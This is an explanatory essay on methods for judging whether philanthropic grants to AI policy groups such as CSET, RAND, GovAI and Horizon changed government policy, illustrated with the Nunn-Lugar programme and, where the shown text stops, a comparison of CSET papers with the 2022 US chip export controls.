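# Judging whether effective-altruist grants to AI policy institutions changed policy

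## The grants and what it means to say they changed policy

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources. Some of its followers concluded that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and donors who shared the worry began to fund research and advice to improve how governments respond. Since 2019 these donors have funded a new think tank in Washington, research groups in the United States and Britain, and the salaries of fellows who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Supporters and critics both tend to assume that the grants have changed policy. Testing that assumption takes care, partly because "changed policy" can mean several different things.

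Most of the money came through Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across causes including malaria, housing and farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving 2025). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly as an outsourced team for Good Ventures. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025) says the new name reflects that it now advises many donors. For most grants, Coefficient Giving investigates a proposal and then recommends it to an outside funding partner, which pays the grant. A grant commonly attributed to Open Philanthropy may therefore appear in tax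 records under the name of Good Ventures or another funder.

The organisation chooses causes by how important they are, how little funding they already receive, and how much additional funding would help. AI policy looked strong on the first two. Companies competing to build AI benefit from faster progress, while much of the risk falls on other people, so they have too little commercial reason to invest in safety. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers grants up to 2020, set the aim as better outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. It also acknowledged that, for many policies a donor might push, the staff could not tell whether success would be good or bad in the long run.

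Because of that doubt, Open Philanthropy mostly funded research, training, and advice to officials rather than campaigns for particular laws. When it explained its first large policy grant, it predicted that demands for government action on AI would grow and that the details would matter a great deal, but said nobody could yet foresee them. It also thought that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races. The grants were meant to produce well-informed officials, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary advocacy, where one can at least check whether the bill passed.

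### The main grants

Four recipients stand out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant that launched it under Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Matheny later worked in the Biden White House and then became president of RAND, a much older and larger policy research organisation. Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend most of its gifts to RAND. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), originally part of Oxford University, researches AI governance and trains people for careers in it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains and pays fellows and places them in government offices and think tanks.

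Most of the figures below come from Open Philanthropy's grant entries. Some of these entries also appear on the site of its main donor, Good Ventures, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Longterm Wiki, a public website, reproduces others, such as *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The 2023 figure for Horizon comes from US tax filings, as reported in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

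| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund | Open Philanthropy |
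| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $13.5 million in three gifts | Training, research, and the Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Methods for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |
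| GovAI | May 2023 | $3 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | October and November 2024 | $3.5 million in three grants | General support | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February and June 2025 | About $5.8 million in three grants | General support | Longterm Wiki, Good Ventures |
| Horizon | January 2022 | $2.87 million | First cohort of fellows, before Horizon had its own legal form | Open Philanthropy |
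| Horizon | 2023 | $11.84 million | General support | Grantable |

These entries add up to about $171 million, three-fifths of it for CSET. Not all of that went to AI policy, since Horizon's fellows also work on biosecurity and part of the RAND money supported a graduate school and a new centre for China studies. But the total also omits $14 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND for biosecurity, an early $450,000 it paid for visiting researchers at GovAI, and GovAI grants of December 2021 and May 2025 that the later entries mention.

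Published grant amounts are sometimes revised, and sources can disagree about them. Open Philanthropy revised its entry for GovAI's May 2023 grant to $1.5 million in March 2024, then doubled that figure in July 2024. In August 2021, CSET announced that its main funder had increased its grant by $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's own entry gives. Anyone who calculates results per dollar should say which figure they used.

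Some grants never appear in the public database. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says that the organisation published almost all of its grants but withheld some for safety, for privacy, or because the grantee worked on a contentious political issue and publicity would help its opponents prepare. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* keeps a similar exception and promises to list the "vast majority" of grants in separate databases for each fund. Coefficient Giving also stopped producing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025. Politically sensitive grants, which an evaluator of policy influence most wants to see, are therefore the most likely to be missing.

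The main visible gap is in Horizon's funding. When Politico reported on the fellowship in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. Tax filings later compiled by Grantable show $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022. They also show that about $17.4 million, more than half of the $30.1 million in grants on record for Horizon between 2022 and 2024, came through three large hosts of donor-advised funds, which let donors give without appearing in the recipient's records. The filings name only the hosts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that money, if any, came from the people behind Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

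### Impact, attribution and contribution

Open Philanthropy explained its interest in policy with a story from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, warned that nuclear weapons could slip out of control. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Later that year the two senators introduced a law to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and if so, the two foundations got exceptionally good value for their money.

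But in a footnote to the same article, Open Philanthropy quotes Carter's own account that Nunn, Lugar and their staff turned out to be working on a similar scheme already. After the briefing, Carter stayed behind with three of the staff to draft the bill.

Whether the foundations changed policy depends on which of three claims is meant. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If the senators would have passed much the same law anyway, the foundations' counterfactual impact was small, however impressed Nunn was. *Attribution* assigns the result, or a share of it, to one of several causes, which here include the foundations, Carter, and the senators and their staff. *Contribution*, the most modest claim, means that the grant played a causal part in the result, whether or not the result depended on it. The foundations plainly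 contributed, since they paid for a study whose co-author then helped to write the bill.

Counterfactual impact and attribution can give very different results. Suppose a bill needs the support of two senators, and two grants each win over one of them. The bill would fail without either grant, so each donor can truthfully claim the whole law as counterfactual impact, and the law is counted twice. If either grant alone would have won over both senators, the bill would still pass without one of them. Each grant then has a counterfactual impact of zero, although there would have been no law if neither had been made. Attribution avoids the double count by making the shares add up to one, but the evaluator has to choose the rule for dividing them, such as equally, by money spent or by effort.

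A donor deciding where to send the next million dollars needs to know the counterfactual impact, or what the money would change, while a historian of the law may only need to know whether a grant contributed. It is a mistake to treat evidence of contribution, which is fairly easy to collect, as proof of counterfactual impact.

### Three links from money to results

Between a grant and a better world lie three causal steps, and each can fail separately.

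The first link, the funding link, holds if the grant changed what the grantee did. This is easy to show for CSET, because the grant created it. CSET reported that by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. The link is harder to show for RAND, which existed long before the gifts and had other income, so it might have found money for the same studies anyway. RAND and CSET both told Politico that donors have no say over their findings. Even if that is true, a grant can still have determined whether the research took place.

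The next question, the policy link, is whether the grantee's work changed a law, a rule, a budget or an official decision. Reports, briefings, citations in government documents and former staff taking government jobs can be steps toward such a change, but they are not changes in policy themselves. Even a citation doesn't show that the work changed a decision, because officials also cite work they would have agreed with anyway.

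The outcome link concerns whether the policy changed anything in the world, and in which direction. A grant can easily pass the first two tests and still have done harm. Open Philanthropy itself wrote that tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. It calls this sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether an effect is good or bad rather than about its size.

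The claim that fellowship money changed Senator Todd Young's policy on AI in 2023 appears to pass the funding link but fails the policy link. Young was one of three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and his office had a Horizon fellow whose salary came from outside. Without that money, the fellow would have needed another sponsor to work there. But Young's office told Politico that the fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and spent more time on Young's role in a national commission on biotechnology. An office might well play down the role of an outsider paid by a donor, so the statement does not prove that the fellow had no influence. Still, the claim needs positive evidence, and the fellow's presence in the office is not enough. A claim that the fellow affected biotechnology policy would need separate evidence.

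The link to policy is also unproven in the case of Senator Jim Banks. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill but got no reply, according to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Unlike in Young's case, where some evidence counts against a link to policy, there is no evidence either way, so an evaluator should leave the claim open.

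### Four ways a policy can differ

If the policy link holds, the grantee made a difference to a rule, and the next question is what kind. The simplest kind is existence, where there would have been no rule without the grantee. The grantee can also affect timing, if officials would have acted anyway but later. It can affect content, such as who the rule covers, where it sets a threshold or how much money comes with it. And it can affect duration, if its work helps a rule survive a change of government or an attempt at repeal.

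These effects differ enormously in size. A hypothetical rule that does 10 units of good a year for ten years does 100 units in all.

- If the rule would not have existed without the grantee, the grantee's impact is the full 100.
- If the grantee brought it forward by six months and it still ends on the same date, the impact is 5.
- If better drafting raised its effect from 10 units a year to 11, the impact is 10.
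- If the grantee's defence of the rule kept it in force for two extra years, the impact is 20.

In each of these cases the grantee could truthfully say that it had shaped the rule, but readers tend to take that claim to mean the first case.

The arithmetic assumes that every year is worth the same, which is often wrong. With Soviet warheads, the months when command was breaking down were probably worth more than any later year, so a small gain in time could have mattered a great deal. Nunn recalled that senators reached a consensus within three or four weeks of Carter's briefing, so it is a serious possibility that the foundations' grants affected the programme's timing. They may also have affected its content, since Carter helped to draft the text. The claim that the programme would not have existed without the grants is the weakest of the four, because a scheme was already under way in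 the senators' offices. As for duration, the programme was revised several times and extended to other weapons and countries, and one report is unlikely to account for all of that.

An executive order on AI binds only until a president revokes it, so an evaluator who credits a grantee with the order has to consider how long it lasted. A clause that survives in a large statute may be worth more than a celebrated order that the next administration cancels.

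### What "without the grant" leaves open

All these comparisons require a description of what would have happened without the grant. If that description is vague, admirers assume that nobody else would have done the grantee's work, and sceptics assume that someone else would have done it just as well.

Another funder might have stepped in. CSET had other supporters by 2021, including the Hewlett Foundation, and later received $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for its work on AI and cybersecurity. GovAI received $756,000 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. These grants show that other donors were interested, but the McGovern grant is less than one per cent of what Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET. Later donors may also have given only because someone else had already paid to build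 the institution and prove that it worked, so their grants are poor evidence that they would have founded it. Open Philanthropy believed in 2019 that no comparable chance to fill this gap would come along for some time. It was an interested party, but the figures broadly support its view. A smaller or later CSET is more believable than either the same centre under another donor or no research of this kind at all.

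Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that Horizon's fellowship can absorb more money without necessarily displacing other funders. If so, an extra gift today pays for extra fellows. Whether someone else would have paid for the first cohort in 2022 is a separate question.

The staff might also have done similar work elsewhere. CSET's founders were already experts before the grant. Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. William Hannas had been the primary analyst of Chinese science and technology at a CIA centre for open sources. Ben Buchanan was teaching at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity between states. Helen Toner had been advising policymakers on AI while at Open Philanthropy. Without the centre, several of them would presumably have gone on writing and advising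 in other jobs, and some of what they told officials as CSET staff would have reached the same people. The grant's effect was the difference that came from working together, with shared data, a larger staff and several years of secure funding. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, stressed the secure funding, saying that researchers could choose the most important topics because no sponsor held them to short-term deliverables. The difference may be large, but it is smaller than everything these people achieved while CSET employed them.

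Officials could also have sought advice elsewhere. A senator's office that wanted a technical adviser could have applied to TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, both of which fund fellows in Congress. A department that wanted a paper on AI and security could choose among half a dozen think tanks. But some of those substitutes depended on the same donor. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had also paid for AI policy work at the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Wilson Center and Stanford. If it had withheld only the CSET grant, these groups could still have given some of the same advice, but without the whole grant programme many of the substitutes would have been lost too.

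So the impact of one grant and the impact of all of them are separate questions. The first bears on whether to renew CSET's funding, and the second on whether the donor should have entered AI policy at all. Adding up the impacts of individual grants doesn't give their combined impact, as the example of the two senators showed. When grants can substitute for each other, each may seem to have made no difference even though together they mattered a great deal. When grants depend on each other, each may be credited with the whole result.

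The answer also depends on the date by which outcomes are compared. An official may have nobody else to ask within a few months, but in a subject that has become as prominent as AI, someone else will probably have made the same suggestion within five years. The question should therefore specify which grant is removed, what else stays the same, and the date. For example, what would officials have decided by the end of 2022 if Open Philanthropy had not made its January 2019 grant but had made its others, and Georgetown had been free to seek money elsewhere?

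## Gathering and testing evidence of influence

Suppose a think tank wins a grant and in March publishes a report proposing that companies tell a federal agency about serious AI accidents within ten days. In November the agency issues a rule that requires exactly that, partly in the report's words. The think tank tells its donor that it changed policy. An evaluator can check this claim in four steps, and the order matters.

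1. State the claim so that evidence could prove it wrong. "The report influenced the rule" can hardly fail. "Without the report, the agency would not have issued an accident rule before the end of the following year" can.
2. List the rival explanations. Agency staff may have been drafting a rule already, or the White House may have ordered one. Another organisation may have made the same proposal. The report and the rule may both have copied the reporting rules for aircraft accidents.
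3. Write down what traces each explanation would leave. If staff were already at work, there should be drafts from before March. If both texts copied the aviation rules, the shared wording should appear there too.
4. Look for all of these traces, including the ones that would sink the claim.

An evaluator who starts with the files will nearly always find something that fits a claim of influence, because a busy think tank has published on most subjects in its field and met most of the relevant officials.

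### The four tests of process tracing

In process tracing, political scientists test a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that the claim and its rivals would each leave. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies these tests by whether failing would rule out the claim and whether passing would be enough to confirm it.

If the answer to both questions is no, the evidence is a *straw in the wind*. For example, the claim becomes slightly more likely if agency staff came to the report's launch, and slightly less likely if they didn't.

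A *hoop test* is one that the claim has to pass, although passing doesn't confirm it. If the agency got the idea from the report, it can't have settled on the rule before it knew what the report proposed. A complete draft of the rule from January would therefore refute the claim. A first draft from May would be consistent with the claim, but also with an order from the White House in April. Many claims of influence rest only on a hoop test, because they establish only that the report came first and dealt with the right subject.

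Passing a *smoking gun* test is enough to confirm the claim, while failing it only weakens the claim. For example, an evaluator might find an April email in which the head of the office, who had shelved the idea a year earlier, told staff to draft a rule because the report had changed her mind. If no such email turns up, the claim may still be true, because officials make many decisions in meetings and by phone.

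A *doubly decisive* test confirms the claim and rules out rival explanations. For the claim to pass, the agency's records would have to show that it dropped the idea in February, that nobody else raised it afterwards, and that it reopened the file because of the report. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

Collier treats the four categories as a rough guide, because the same evidence can count differently depending on how the evaluator words the claim. Borrowed wording in a rule is close to a smoking gun that somebody at the agency read the report. It is much weaker evidence that there would have been no rule without the report, since an agency that has already decided to act will readily copy a well-drafted paragraph.

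Rival explanations can also be true at the same time. Collier added this possibility to his account in 2019, drawing on work by Sherry Zaks. For example, the agency may have been drafting a rule since January and then taken the ten-day deadline from the report. The report would then have influenced the rule's content without causing the agency to write it.

### Contribution analysis

Process tracing works best on a single disputed step. For the whole chain from grant to policy, many evaluators use contribution analysis. Mayne (2008) proposed this method in *Contribution analysis* for programmes where nobody can run an experiment. The evaluator first sets out the causal question, and then a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how the programme should have led to the result. The evaluator then gathers the existing evidence for each step, writes an account of the programme's contribution,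 marks the account's weak points, looks for more evidence on them, and revises the account.

For the accident rule, the theory of change might be that the grant paid two researchers, who wrote the report, an official read it and persuaded her superior, and the agency issued the rule. Payslips and publication dates can confirm the early steps, and the rule clearly exists. The least certain part is whether the official read the report and persuaded her superior, so the evaluator should focus most of the interviews on that. The evaluator also has to account for other influences, such as a widely reported AI accident in June.

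Under this method, the evaluator can call the programme a contributory cause if the steps happened as described and the other main influences don't explain the result. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defines a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. For example, the June accident, a willing agency head and the report may together have been enough to produce the rule, while the accident and the agency head would not have been enough without the report.

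Even so, the report's counterfactual impact could be close to zero if another think tank had a similar paper ready. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), which applies contribution analysis to advocacy, therefore advises against using the method to establish attribution or return on investment. A donor can use it to find weak points in a grantee's claim of influence, but not to work out the impact of each dollar.

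### Putting numbers on the evidence

Most evidence falls between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to work out how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose that, before comparing the texts, the evaluator puts the chance that the policy rule depended on the report at 20 per cent. Suppose also that borrowed wording is three times as likely if the policy rule depended on the report as it would be if the policy rule was coming anyway.

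In 100 cases like this one, the rule would have depended on the report in 20. If borrowed wording appears in 60 per cent of those 20 and 20 per cent of the other 80, the evaluator will find it in 12 cases where the rule depended on the report and 16 where the wording was due to coincidence or convenience. Given the borrowed wording, the probability that the rule depended on the report is therefore 12 out of 28, or about 43 per cent. Expressed as odds, the starting 1 to 4 is multiplied by 3 (60 per cent divided by 20 per cent) to give 3 to 4.

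Discovering the borrowed wording has more than doubled the probability that the rule depended on the report, but the rule would probably still have appeared without the report. With a smaller ratio, the borrowed wording would barely change that probability.

| How many times likelier the wording is if the rule depended on the report | Probability that it did |
|---|---|
| 1 (the wording is no guide) | 20% |
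| 1.2 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |

The ratio depends mostly on how often officials borrow wording when they would have acted anyway. If the agency habitually copies from outside papers, the ratio is close to 1. It also falls if the evaluator compared a hundred reports with every recent rule and picked the best match, since a search that wide would find a match even if the think tank had no influence.

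The absence of expected evidence also changes the estimate. If the rule shared no wording with the report, 8 cases of dependence and 64 of independence would remain, and the probability of dependence would fall from 20 to 11 per cent.

A second piece of evidence can raise the figure again, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose an official says the report was decisive, and she is three times as likely to say so if it's true than if it's false. The odds triple to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. But if she formed that opinion when the think tank showed her the matching paragraphs, her statement mostly repeats the first piece of evidence, and multiplying by 3 again would be a mistake.

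### Where the starting probability comes from

Given the same evidence of borrowed wording, an evaluator who starts with a probability of 5 per cent ends at 14 per cent, and one who starts at 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to justify their starting figure, which they can do partly with research on lobbying.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid the usual focus on famous victories. They sampled organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. The answers gave 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted the participants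 into 214 "sides", each made up of those who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

Policy changed on only 41 per cent of the issues. The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on which resource the researchers counted, which is about as often as chance would predict. For individual organisations, every measure of resources had a correlation with success below 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and department officials, helped a side more than money did.

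One of the failures was a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent phone tax dating from 1898. Nearly 100 groups supported it, nobody organised against it, and only two House members voted no in May 2000. Then the Senate ran out of time, the budget surplus disappeared, and the bill died. Anyone judging the campaign by its result would have called it a bad one.

Money may still have an effect. Opponents often match each other's spending, rich and poor groups join the same side, and organisations spend most where they expect a hard fight, and any of these could hide the effect. The sample also leaned towards Congress and probably undercounts decisions that agencies make alone, like the invented accident rule. A grant that creates the only expert group on a neglected subject also differs from one that adds another lobbyist to a crowded field.

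Baumgartner and colleagues counted an average of 23 major participants on each issue, and about 40 per cent of all participants were government officials. The initial probability assigned to a claim that one outside organisation was indispensable should therefore be low. Twenty per cent is high for a typical participant, but reasonable for a group that was almost alone in working on the subject.

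Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, would distrust this kind of arithmetic altogether. They compare two American campaigns with similar strategies and heavy backing: health care reform, which Congress passed in 2010, and a limit on carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly luck. Tactics that work once also stop working when opponents learn to copy or counter them, so lists of best practices soon go out of date. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles likened political opportunity to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because advocates must be prepared but chance mostly decides when an opportunity comes.

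"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" concludes that evaluating advocacy is a craft, closer to intelligence analysis than to science. It recommends that funders employ people who know the politics well, and that they trust these people's judgement. It also recommends assessing organisations and whole portfolios over many years instead of trying to measure single projects.

A figure like 43 per cent is a judgement expressed as a number. But when the people with the trained judgement work for the funder, they are assessing their own past decisions, and writing down the starting probability and the ratio at least lets an outsider say which of the two is wrong. Luck is a strong reason to assess a whole portfolio, since averaging over fifty grants evens it out, but if all fifty grantees exaggerate their influence, the average will be exaggerated too.

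### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six common kinds of evidence by what each can show at its best.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and dated documents | Who proposed what, and whether officials had the idea first | Agencies keep and release only some papers, and conversations leave none |
| Officials' testimony | Why they acted and what else they had considered | Officials flatter allies, like to seem independent, and forget |
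| Staff moves | That someone who shared the grantee's ideas had access to a decision | Offices hire people who already agree with them, and good candidates would often have got the job anyway |
| Citations | That someone in government knew of the work | Officials cite what supports a decision already made, and often don't cite what persuaded them |
| Briefing counts | Effort and access | Friendly offices are the easiest to brief, and the grantee does the counting |
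| Grantees' own reports | Which decisions are worth investigating | Grantees want the next grant, so they tell of successes and leave out failures |

The order can vary by case. For example, a vague thank-you from an official is weaker evidence than a citation in the passage where an agency explains why it chose a threshold.

An evaluator should begin with freedom-of-information requests, successive drafts and public comments on a proposed rule before interviewing anyone, because dated documents can supply a hoop test that doesn't depend on people's memories or interests. The best opening question to an official is "Where did this provision come from?" Asking first whether the think tank influenced it would suggest which answer the evaluator wants.

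The people around a grantee are not neutral either. Teles and Schmitt observe that organisations competing for the same money tend to judge each other too harshly, that leaders who are friends are too generous, and that all advocates have reason to overstate their own importance. An evaluator should therefore talk to rivals, friends and at least one person who opposed the policy. An opponent has little to gain from crediting the think tank with his defeat, unless he wants to blame outside money for it.

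Counts are among the weakest evidence of influence, even though they fill most annual reports. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) calls counting visits to policymakers necessary but not sufficient, because it may reveal little about whether the visits changed anyone's attitude or actions. Teles puts report downloads among the "vanity metrics" that funders encourage when they demand numbers. Counts are more useful for ruling out particular routes of influence. If a grantee never briefed the office that wrote the rule, and nobody there received the report, anyone claiming influence has to show that it came by another route.

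### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Open Philanthropy cited the Nunn-Lugar programme as an inspiration for its AI grants, but said it was not comparing the risks of AI to those of loose nuclear weapons. The case has unusually good evidence. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review of sources hosted on Open Philanthropy's website, collects the participants' memoirs, the foundations' accounts and later research.

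Before Ash Carter's report reached the senators, Senator Sam Nunn was already convinced that the United States should help secure the Soviet arsenal, having visited Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed an amendment to spend defence money on this, on humanitarian aid and on help for Soviet officers. The White House gave little support, many in Congress saw it as foreign aid, and they withdrew it on 13 November. Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar on 19 November, and two days later he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. By the end of the month the Senate had voted 86 to 8 for a $500 million programme.

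Nunn tried twice within weeks and succeeded only after the briefing, so several of the accounts treat the failed amendment as something like the control group in an experiment. But by the second attempt Lugar had also brought Republican support, and the new bill was sold as national security rather than aid. Between late October and 15 November, four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister of atomic energy, had been in Washington asking for help with the weapons. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. The sequence of events is therefore a hoop test that both the report and the rival explanations pass.

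Establishing even the order of events requires accurate dates. In the 1995 speech in which Nunn described the report's "astounding effect", he placed Carter's presentation in early November. If he was right, the amendment failed after the briefing, and the comparison is invalid. The accounts that give an exact date agree on 19 November, so Nunn probably misremembered, which is a good reason to trust dated documents over recollection.

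Nunn's testimony is still strong evidence of its kind. He and Lugar said that colleagues who had opposed aid to the Soviet Union changed their minds after hearing Carter's analysis, because they decided that the danger mattered more. The two senators called it the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had seen. They had reasons to be generous, since they had known Carter for years and were describing the origins of their greatest success. But they would have been less likely to give such a specific account if the briefing had made no difference.

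The failed amendment is further evidence that the law could have passed without the report. Nunn's office had just tried to pass a similar scheme, and many of its provisions ended up in the final act. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar bill through without the report, but almost certainly not as fast.

That makes the report's influence on timing the best-supported claim. Congress was days from adjourning for the year, so a bill that missed the November vote would have had to wait until 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The report's influence on the law's content is harder to judge. Carter helped draft the law, but Soskis left open how much of the report went into the text. A line-by-line comparison of the report, the failed amendment and the act could settle this. Provisions that appear in the report and the act, but not in the amendment, would be the best evidence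 of Carter's influence.

The foundations have a stronger claim to influence if their earlier grants are counted. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, credits the whole approach to a team at Harvard and Stanford funded by Carnegie and other private donors. Carter and his Stanford colleague William Perry had often met both senators at Carnegie's meetings, so some of what looks like Nunn's independent thinking may have come from them. If so, the staff's scheme was partly a result of philanthropy, not a competing explanation for the policy. But the credit would then belong to many years of grants, including $5 million that MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution in 1989, and the success would have cost much more than one report.

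The first link, from the money to the work, is also uncertain, because Soskis could not establish whether Carter's team would have done some version of the study with university funds alone. He still found the question of impact better resolved here than in the other cases of philanthropy he had examined. Evaluators of AI grants mostly have no memoirs and few internal papers to work from, so they should expect to settle less.

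## CSET and the 2022 controls on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued a rule that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The White House had spent most of two years preparing it. If CSET's work led to this rule, few AI policy grants can have had a larger effect.

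The case for crediting CSET looks strong. Between 2019 and early 2021 its researchers worked out which machines Chinese chipmakers could not replace, and urged the United States and its allies to stop selling them. Saif Khan, who wrote the main papers, then joined the Biden administration, as did his CSET colleagues Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, the new staff were told as early as the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. They turned their ideas into a plan with the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said that CSET and the National Security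 Commission on AI (NSCAI) were the two most influential outside institutions working on such policies.

### What CSET proposed

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography, and finer printing makes chips faster and cheaper. Each generation of chips has a label in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. In 2019 the best factories were preparing to make 5 nm chips, which required extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. For generations between 45 and 7 nm, factories used older "immersion" machines from ASML or Japan's Nikon.

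In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (December 2019) identified these machines as the main weak point in China's chip supply. He estimated that without them and American and Japanese tools for other steps, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best. But he stopped short of recommending controls, which might cost the toolmakers revenue, push them to move abroad and provoke Chinese retaliation.

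Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, called on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse export licences for the key chipmaking tools by default. They also wanted sales of finished chips to China to continue for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese firms would have less reason to make their own. As long as China had to import its best chips, the exporting countries could refuse to supply particular buyers, such as the army or the surveillance agencies.

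The fullest version appeared in January 2021, the month Biden took office. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) listed possible controls on tools, materials, design software, chips and cloud computing, and explained when to use each. He also proposed, in a short passage on AI governance, that governments track sales of the chips used to train advanced AI and, if necessary, deny those chips to developers who were acting unsafely.

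Khan also testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2021, and CSET sent comments on semiconductor supply chains to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule. The claim therefore passes a basic hoop test, since the proposals predate the rule and CSET had a way to reach the bureau.

### Comparing the papers with the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine changes. The table compares the most important provisions with Khan's recommendations.

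| Subject | CSET's papers | October 2022 rule | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese factories | Refuse licences by default | Refuse by default if the factory is Chinese-owned | Yes |
| Threshold for logic chips, which do the calculating | Four options, with 28 or 16 nm the most sustainable | 16 or 14 nm and below | Yes |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption, with conditions | Decide case by case | Mostly |
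| Technical support for Chinese factories | Control technical data, which would also stop foreign firms repairing tools | Americans need a licence to support advanced factories | Partly |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them sparingly, if allies won't cooperate | Control advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, and supplies to 28 Chinese entities | Partly |
| Sales of AI chips to China | Allow civilian sales and refuse dangerous users | Refuse the most powerful chips by default | No |
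| Immersion lithography machines | Top priority, along with EUV | Dutch and Japanese makers could still sell them | No |
| Allies | Act with the other producing countries or not at all | The United States acted first, alone | No |
| Memory chips | Little attention | Thresholds for two kinds of memory | No |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | Not covered | No |

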